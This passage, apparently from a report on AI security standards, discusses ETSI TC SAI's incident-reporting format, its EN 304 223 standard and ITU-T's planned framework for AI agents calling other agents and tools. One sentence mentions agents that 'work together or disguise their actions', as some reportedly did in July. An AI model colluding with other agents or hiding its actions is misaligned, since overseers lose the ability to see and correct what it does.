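A common format for incident reports could help with the shortage of real cases, which has hampered this work from the beginning. If companies used it, TC SAI could see which failures were common and which of them its requirements missed. But a format would not require companies to report incidents, and they have obvious reasons not to.

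ETSI's web page for the committee also lists a document on understanding and preventing harm from generative AI and another on security requirements for AI computing platforms. The first appears to be part of the societal work that the committee added to its remit in 2023. The second covers the same subject as an earlier ISG SAI report.

There is less visible work on agents. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2026), an entry in the programme of its October security conference, lists a talk by Scott Cadzow on the standard as "the baseline for addressing agentic AI". The title suggests that Cadzow, who chairs the committee, regards the existing text as the place to start. That is reasonable for permissions but less convincing for agents that work together or disguise their actions, as some did in July. The committee's web page shows neither a separate document on agents nor a planned revision of the standard,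 although it displays only part of the work programme.

ITU-T has taken up agents more directly. According to ITU, Arnaud Taddei, who chairs ITU-T's security group, said before a March 2026 workshop that there was no model for securing agents from different providers in a compatible way, and that "now is the good moment to do standardization". One planned Recommendation, *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent*, would cover agents that call on other agents and tools. China Mobile, the Chinese research academy CAICT and Ant Group support the work.

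Timing matters more here than for most of EN 304 223 because agents from different companies will have to work together, so a poor design adopted early would be hard to replace. But ITU-T does not expect to finish until the first quarter of 2028. At METR's latest estimated rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double about four times by then, and the providers' own methods may have become the standard in practice.
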